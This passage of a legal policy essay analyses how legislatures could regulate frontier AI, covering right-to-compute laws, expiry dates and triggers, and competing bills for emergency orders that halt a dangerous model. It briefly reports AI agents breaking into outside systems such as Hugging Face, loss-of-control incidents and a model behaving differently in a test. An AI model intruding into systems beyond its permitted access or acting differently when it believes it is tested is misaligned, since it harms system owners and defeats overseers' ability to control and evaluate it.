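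Some judges have favored a more flexible method. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), about a man who lied about winning a military medal, Justice Breyer weighed the harm to speech against the importance of the government's aim and the available alternatives. Only one other justice joined his opinion. European courts come closer to the graduated approach through the principle of proportionality, which requires that a measure be suitable and necessary and that its disadvantages not be disproportionate to its aims. The court in *Pfizer* applied this principle to the antibiotic ban.

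An American legislature can reduce the mismatch by regulating conduct where it can. For example, if a state evaluator runs the test, the state gets the results without making the company express an opinion. However, compulsory inspections raise separate questions about searches.

### Right-to-compute laws

A legislature cannot lower the level of review that the Constitution requires, but it can require closer review by statute. Congress did this for religion in 1993 with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which requires the government to justify substantial burdens on religious practice under strict scrutiny. Three years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had adopted a more lenient test for general laws that burden religious practice.

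Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires government restrictions on the private ownership or use of computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Its examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and having a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. The list does not mention catastrophic risk from frontier models, but it is not exhaustive.

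The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted a version of the Montana act for other states. Legislators in Ohio introduced a similar bill, and some in New Hampshire proposed a constitutional amendment. No court seems to have applied the Montana act to an AI safety rule in a published decision.

Supporters can fairly say that rational basis review offers computer users almost no protection. Under *Beach*, a state could limit private computing for a reason its lawyers thought of during the lawsuit. People also use computers to speak, do research and run businesses, so a badly drafted limit could affect those who have nothing to do with frontier models.

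The main problem with the Montana test is that it sets much the same standard for a 30-day wait as for a permanent ban. The wait is easier to defend as narrowly tailored, but the state must still show that it is "demonstrably necessary", which is difficult when the danger is new and experts disagree. The 90-day rule would probably fail for the same reasons it would fail strict scrutiny. Montana might argue that releasing an untested model is not a "lawful purpose" once the rule forbids it, but that argument would justify any restriction, and a judge would probably reject it.

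The act is an ordinary statute, so the legislature that passed it could pass the ninety-day rule next year and exempt that rule from the act. In practice, the act mostly constrains agencies and local governments. A constitutional amendment like the one proposed in New Hampshire would bind legislators too.

A legislature that wants more protection than rational basis review provides could write a graduated test. It might require substantial evidence of danger to justify mandatory testing or a short delay, and clear and convincing evidence to justify any restriction that lasts more than a year.

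### Expiry dates, reviews and triggers

A rule that fits today's evidence may not fit next year's models. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that more efficient training could produce dangerous models below SB 53's computation threshold. A fixed threshold can also come to cover ordinary models, as the EU's may. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and observe that the final draft of SB 1047 provided for almost no updating.

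An expiry date ends a rule unless the legislature renews it, which puts the burden on the rule's supporters. But an expiry date does not guarantee that anyone will weigh the evidence. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not act, and in 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire.

A scheduled review keeps the rule in force while someone re-examines it. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, which is faster but gives an official more power. Weil and colleagues suggest limiting this power with a clause that states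 the law's purpose, so that officials cannot extend a rule about extreme risks to everyday chatbots.

Reviews also help a restriction survive in court by keeping its evidence current. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Voting Rights Act formula that determined which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules. Congress had renewed the Act in 2006 on a large record, but the formula still relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Reviews matter even more for AI restrictions because evidence about AI goes out of date much faster.

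A trigger changes a rule automatically when a specified event occurs. It can tighten the rule after an incident or loosen it after a good record. For example, Weil and colleagues propose exempting a model from some duties if it has not contributed to a particular risk after months of use.

The ninety-day rule could combine these devices as follows.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| The law takes effect | Developers must report test results and any unauthorized intrusion by a model, harmful or not. Independent testing becomes compulsory. |
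| Six months later | A 30-day wait begins to apply, and becomes 90 days if the test reveals a specified fault. |
| A developer's model breaks into an outside system | The full 90 days apply to that developer's next model. |
| Three of a developer's models in a row pass, with no incidents | The wait no longer applies to its next model, but the test does. |
| Every year | The agency publishes what evaluators found that developers had missed, and reviews the capability threshold. |
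| After three years | The wait expires unless the legislature renews it. Reporting and testing continue. |

Only the wait expires, because it has the weakest evidence behind it. Three years is long enough to estimate more precisely how often models have serious missed faults. If developers submit 20 models a year and evaluators find such a fault in two of them, the observed rate after one year is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. After three years at the same rate, with faults in six of 60 models, the range narrows to 4% to 21%.

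The penalties have to match the triggers. A developer that would lose $40 million from a 90-day wait has little reason to report an intrusion if hiding it risks a fine of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53. If the state discovers a quarter of hidden incidents and then imposes both the wait and a fine, the fine must exceed $120 million before honesty is cheaper:

0.25 × ($40 million + $120 million) = $40 million.

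A legislature that doesn't want fines of that size could base the trigger on tests by evaluators it appoints, since the developer cannot withhold those results.

### When the first clear evidence is the disaster

A graduated approach works only if useful evidence arrives before the worst harm does. California's experience partly supports critics of this approach. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 22 months later. He issued an executive order two months after the breach, and the state has until May 2027 to publish criteria for the organizations that will verify AI companies' safety. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the breach, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the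 breach.

Part of the delay was avoidable. The breach was a serious warning with limited damage, which is the kind of evidence a graduated system should use. But SB 53 did not require anyone to report it, and no heavier rule was ready to take effect. Broad reporting requirements and triggers for heavier rules, both enacted in advance, would fix these problems.

They would not help with a harm that gives no warning. A model might help someone start a pandemic without any smaller incident first, and a test might not reveal the danger. For harms like this, the state should choose its first measure based on severity. If a dangerous release would cause $2 trillion of harm instead of $200 billion, and each measure still prevents the same share of it, the threshold for prohibition in the earlier table falls from 58% to about 6%, and the threshold for the delay falls to about 0.2%. Evidence that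 would otherwise support only disclosure could then justify starting with tests and a delay.

A prohibition would still require evidence of a risk of several percent, and current evidence cannot show that for any particular model. The legislature can prepare for better evidence by authorizing officials in advance to block a dangerous model, since passing a statute after a warning could take too long.

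## Writing a power to stop a dangerous model

A blocking order stops the release or use of one model, so an official or a judge has to single out one company's product, whereas the ninety-day rule applies to every model above its threshold. Anyone drafting this power has to settle who acts first, who carries the burden of proof, what harm counts and how near it must be, how strong the government's proof must be, how much the judge defers, which downsides of the order the judge weighs, and how long the order lasts.

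### The order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the U.S. government forced two Anthropic models off the market without a statute designed for the purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the order to June 12. The order relied on export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology and which nobody had previously extended to the mere use of an AI model. Anthropic responded by blocking both models for everyone.

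The public evidence was slight. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found the model could tell users about security flaws in websites they pointed it at. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told *The Wall Street Journal* that such information is far more useful to defenders than to attackers. A separate Cato commentary noted that the administration gave no public explanation. Outsiders therefore could not tell what harm it feared or how likely it considered that harm.

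Such an order is also hard to challenge. The main export control statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its judicial review provisions. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, but it can't simply ask a judge whether the evidence supports the order. Fable 5 was publicly available again by September.

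Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that Anthropic formally needed no clearance to release the model. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes two critics of the order, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who expected unexplained controls to make companies release new models more slowly. The Institute for Law & AI described the order as a de facto licensing regime and called federal legislation urgent, but took no position on whether the order was wise.

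### Who acts first

In June, Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It later circulated a draft federal bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

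In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main rival bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce act first, by issuing a provisional order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could issue this order on a preliminary determination, and without advance notice if the danger left no time for it.

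A second House bill from July, H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers of the most powerful systems would also have to maintain the technical means to slow or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware (*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

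Two older statutes, like Anthropic's draft, require the agency to ask a judge to act. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act) covers imminent dangers at work, and section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers imminently hazardous chemicals.

| Power | Who can stop the activity | Danger required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
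| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A "present or impending" risk of harm on the same scale |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| OSH Act, section 13 | A judge, at the Secretary of Labor's request | A danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement can remove it |
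| TSCA, section 7 | A judge, at the EPA's request | An imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury |

Anthropic cited these older powers in its defense. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, that Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as one can with urgent dangers from workplaces or chemicals. Cimino is right that a court decides in those cases, but section 13 also lets the judge issue a temporary order, lasting up to five days, without notifying the employer. Mowshowitz sees this as effectively acting first and arguing later. He thinks AI needs a power that explicitly works that way, because some mistakes with frontier models cannot be undone.

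Congress has sometimes let officials stop dangerous work without first going to a judge. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger, for example, must order the miners out. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar power to stop surface mining immediately. The Court held that the danger justified acting before a hearing. A mine operator who asked for temporary relief was entitled to an answer within five days.

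Free speech law makes it harder to write a power to stop the release of an AI model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a man who showed a film without submitting it to state censors, the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, and can hold the film back only briefly before a judge rules. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, Anthropic's draft would easily fit this precedent, but the FRONTIER Act, which allows an order to run for 45 days with almost no judicial review, would be hard to reconcile with it.

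### Who carries the burden, and how firmly

Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act place the burden of proof on the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The government could therefore have to prove its case with evidence that comes mainly from an evaluator the developer chose.

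The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour deadline but requires evaluators to hold a federal license and show that they are independent of the industry. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, likes that specialists do the routine checking and the department steps in only when a risk is imminent. However, only companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would need a licensed evaluator. The emergency power covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary would need another source of evidence about a smaller company. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office that would have to find that evidence.

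Neither Stanciuc nor Hashim reports a standard of proof in Anthropic's draft. If a statute does not set one, civil courts normally require a preponderance of the evidence. Critics have complained that the draft's burden is too high. Whether they are right depends largely on whether the department must prove a serious risk or a probable catastrophe. "Imminent risk" could mean either, and one sentence in the bill could rule out the second meaning.

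The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to show at the developer's first hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase and define it as enough evidence to support a reasonable belief. Officials can suspend a contractor temporarily on adequate evidence, but they need a preponderance of the evidence to exclude it for years. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared adequate evidence to the probable cause that police need for an arrest.

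The standard suits a short order. Contracting law requires stronger proof for the longer exclusion, but the FRONTIER Act sets no higher standard for its final orders, which the Secretary can renew indefinitely.

### What harm, and how soon

The harm thresholds in Anthropic's draft come from California law. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar figures across American bills, which generally set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Section 13 of the OSH Act, by contrast, can apply when a single worker might die.

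The AI Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds, but TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes a power that applies after a covered incident. A loss of control could count even if nobody died, so the breach of Hugging Face might have qualified. If tests showed that a model could help make a biological weapon, however, officials might have to wait for an incident before using the power.

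The most important word to define is "imminent," because a judge could take it to mean that the harm will come soon. That reading would do little damage for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, since the government could return to court when the harm was closer. But suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights tomorrow, and criminals would need a year to build a weapon with them. The judge could refuse to block the release because the harm is a year away, but after tomorrow, blocking the model could no longer prevent that harm.

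The older statutes handle this better because they measure imminence against the government's slower procedures. Under TSCA, a risk is imminent if the injury is likely to happen before the EPA can finish an ordinary rule. An AI statute could define a risk as imminent if waiting for the ordinary procedure would make it too late to prevent the harm.

The FRONTIER Act reaches a similar result, perhaps by accident. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. So the risk has to exist now, but the harm can be years away. Read literally, the definition means that "imminent" adds very little to "catastrophic risk". A developer would argue that Congress must have intended the word to add something, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide the question itself.

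Another gap in the bill is that only Congress could lower the computation threshold for a frontier model to bring smaller models under the emergency power. Officials could use regulation only to raise it.

The EU requires less urgency. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The article does not mention imminence, and the Commission does not need a judge's permission. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

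### How much the judge defers

Under Anthropic's draft, the court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act allows a court to set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge who finds the two sides' experts equally convincing would therefore refuse an order under Anthropic's draft but probably uphold one under the FRONTIER Act.

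Deference to an agency is easiest to justify when its specialists made the decision. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but not to obtain that official's agreement. It requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, and never for a provisional order. A judge might therefore defer to a politician who had overruled the department's own experts.

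A judge who gives no deference might have to decide within days whether a model's behavior in a test came from recklessness or from a belief that nothing was real. Anthropic changed its mind on that question over two months. Congress could instead have judges defer only to technical findings that the department's staff had made in writing and shown to the developer. The judge would decide everything else without deference, including whether the danger justified stopping the model.

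### Which costs the judge weighs

Anthropic's draft requires the court to consider the harm that an order "would cause to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

The omission may matter less than it seems, because the department's evidence of risk would show the judge that harm anyway. Still, a developer would argue that Congress had listed only one side's harms on purpose. The comparison with chemicals also fails here, because TSCA has since 2016 defined an imminently hazardous chemical "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", so the EPA does not have to justify the expense to show that a danger exists. Section 13 of the OSH Act does not tell the judge to consider the employer's losses either.

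Ignoring costs would be a mistake for AI, however. In the earlier calculations, a 90-day delay cost society $2 billion. Stopping a model for that long would therefore do more harm than good if the model would cause only $1 billion in damage, which is about the minimum in these bills, even if that damage were certain. Shorter orders are easier to justify. At the same rate, a 10-day order would cost about $0.22 billion. If it prevented the harm entirely, it would be worthwhile when the probability of harm was above about 22% for a $1 billion harm, or about 0.1% for a $200 billion harm.

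The FRONTIER Act puts its two-sided test in the wrong place. Licensed evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order without making that comparison. However, the bill lets the Secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, which can preserve much of the model's benefit. For example, an order could stop a model from running cybersecurity tools but let hospitals keep using it for medical notes.

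### How long the order lasts

A short order limits the damage from a mistake, provided officials cannot keep renewing it without new reasons. The FRONTIER Act sets a timetable, including a deadline for the developer to apply for a hearing after the Secretary serves a provisional order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing |
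| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision on the application |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires unless the Secretary renews it |

Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

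The weak point is the first 45 days. The Secretary decides the hearing or appoints the officer who conducts it, and no court can review a provisional order until a final order exists. An exception covers claims that the statute itself is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly cover claims that the Secretary misused the statute. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire, a judge may never examine the evidence. In the running example, a 45-day order would cost the developer about $20 million in sales.

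The bill provides some protection by requiring the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and barring a second provisional order on the same facts. Ordinary civil procedure is much stricter. A federal judge's temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side expires after 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side consents to an extension.

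### How real is the risk of abuse?

Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft is clearly the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch." The reasons for that description were the Fable 5 order and a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to drop them. In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported.

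Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it. She reasoned that if the Pentagon did not trust the product, it could simply have stopped using it. The government appealed. In April the D.C. Circuit, hearing a separate challenge under another statute, refused to suspend the designation while that case continued. The court gave more weight to the military's control over how it obtains AI than to Anthropic's financial losses.

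The officials' conduct also made the danger look doubtful. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes one group of officials working to phase out Anthropic's models over six months while another worked to expand agencies' access to them.

The dispute over the supply-chain designation shows that officials may describe a company as a danger for reasons unrelated to danger, and that judges may disagree about how much to interfere. But a designation is different from a blocking order, and one dispute can't show how often a government would misuse a blocking order. Judge Lin ruled about three weeks after the designation, while under the FRONTIER Act a developer with the same complaint about a provisional order might have to wait more than six weeks to reach a judge.

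Both bills are written to stop officials from bypassing their limits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power as the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A Commerce Secretary could still cite a different ground, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners. Anthropic's draft bars other officials from suspending models, but Cimino said it would leave national security powers and export controls in place. Neither bill would clearly have prevented the Fable 5 order.

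Anthropic has since retreated somewhat. Cimino said the power to stop a model should not be so hard to use "that the power never gets used when it's needed", and promised to rewrite the provisions overriding state law, which would have kept state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Anthropic apparently kept some of its objections to a stronger federal power. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that a bipartisan Senate bill stalled partly because Anthropic opposed giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

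On December 7, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and he acknowledged that his team had made mistakes and gone beyond its task. The draft is therefore poor evidence of what Amodei personally wants. In a June essay, he had written that evidence from transparency laws should guide more precise legislation once the risks became clearer.

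### When private groups ask a court to stop AI

In November 2026, advocacy groups sued to halt AI development. Private plaintiffs in such a case carry the burden of proof from the start, and they lack a regulator's power to demand documents or test a model before suing.

Plaintiffs must first show standing. The injury they fear must be certainly impending, or there must at least be a substantial risk of it, and a court may see a danger that everyone on Earth shares equally as more of a political grievance than an injury. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the planet. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2010, holding that a "speculative fear of future harm" does not give anyone standing. Plaintiffs worried about AI have better evidence, since models have already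 broken into real companies' systems, but they would have to connect it to a future injury of their own.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Environmental groups had sought to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. A 5% chance of catastrophe could justify a restriction under the cost-of-error formula, but a private plaintiff would have difficulty getting an injunction on that basis.

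Congress could give private groups a more realistic role. If the Secretary of Labor "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to seek an order under section 13 of the OSH Act, a worker who might be injured can ask a court to compel the Secretary to seek one. An AI statute could let a researcher or an advocacy group with test results demand a written government decision within a fixed time and ask a judge to review a refusal. The challenger would have to prove only that the official had acted unreasonably, and could leave a body with access to the model to prove the danger.

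### Two model clauses

A legislature could combine the better parts of these bills in either of two ways. An act-first clause would let an official stop a model before any hearing:

> The Secretary may order a developer to suspend the release or use of a frontier model for up to 10 days, after finding in writing that (a) test results or incident reports support a reasonable belief that the model presents a material risk of catastrophe, and (b) a court could not act before the harm occurs or becomes impossible to prevent. The Secretary must file the supporting evidence with a court within 48 hours. The court may end the order at any time.

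A court-first clause would leave the decision to a judge:

> A court may order a developer to suspend the release or use of a frontier model for up to 90 days if the Secretary proves by a preponderance of the evidence that the model presents a material risk of catastrophe, whether or not a catastrophe is likely. The court shall weigh the harm the order would cause against the probability and severity of the harm it would prevent, and shall consider narrower restrictions. The court shall rule within 14 days and may suspend the model in the meantime. The court may renew the order only on new proof.

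The main argument for the act-first clause is speed. Even a few hours could matter when a company is about to publish weights or an agent is already breaking into other systems. Mowshowitz adds that the government already acts first, as it did with Fable 5, and that a formal power would at least let the company challenge the decision quickly. Under the clause above, Lutnick would have had two days to show a judge what the Amazon researchers had found. But an official could also use the power as a threat, and if the company gave in privately, there would be no order for a judge to review.

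The court-first clause protects developers better. It requires the government to organize its evidence before doing the developer any harm, and it fits *Freedman* if a court decides that releasing a model is speech. It may not be much slower, since a judge can issue a temporary order the day the government asks for one. That speed depends on the government having evidence a judge can understand at short notice, which is a good reason to require standardized test reports well before any emergency.

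The court-first clause would fail most badly if a judge hesitated and left the model available while the experts argued. The power to suspend the model in the meantime is therefore essential, and the legislature should set a lower standard of proof for using it, such as the reasonable belief in the act-first clause. With that power, the court-first clause is probably enough for a chatbot that the developer can switch off in minutes. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, a legislature could reasonably add the act-first clause and limit it to the days before publication.
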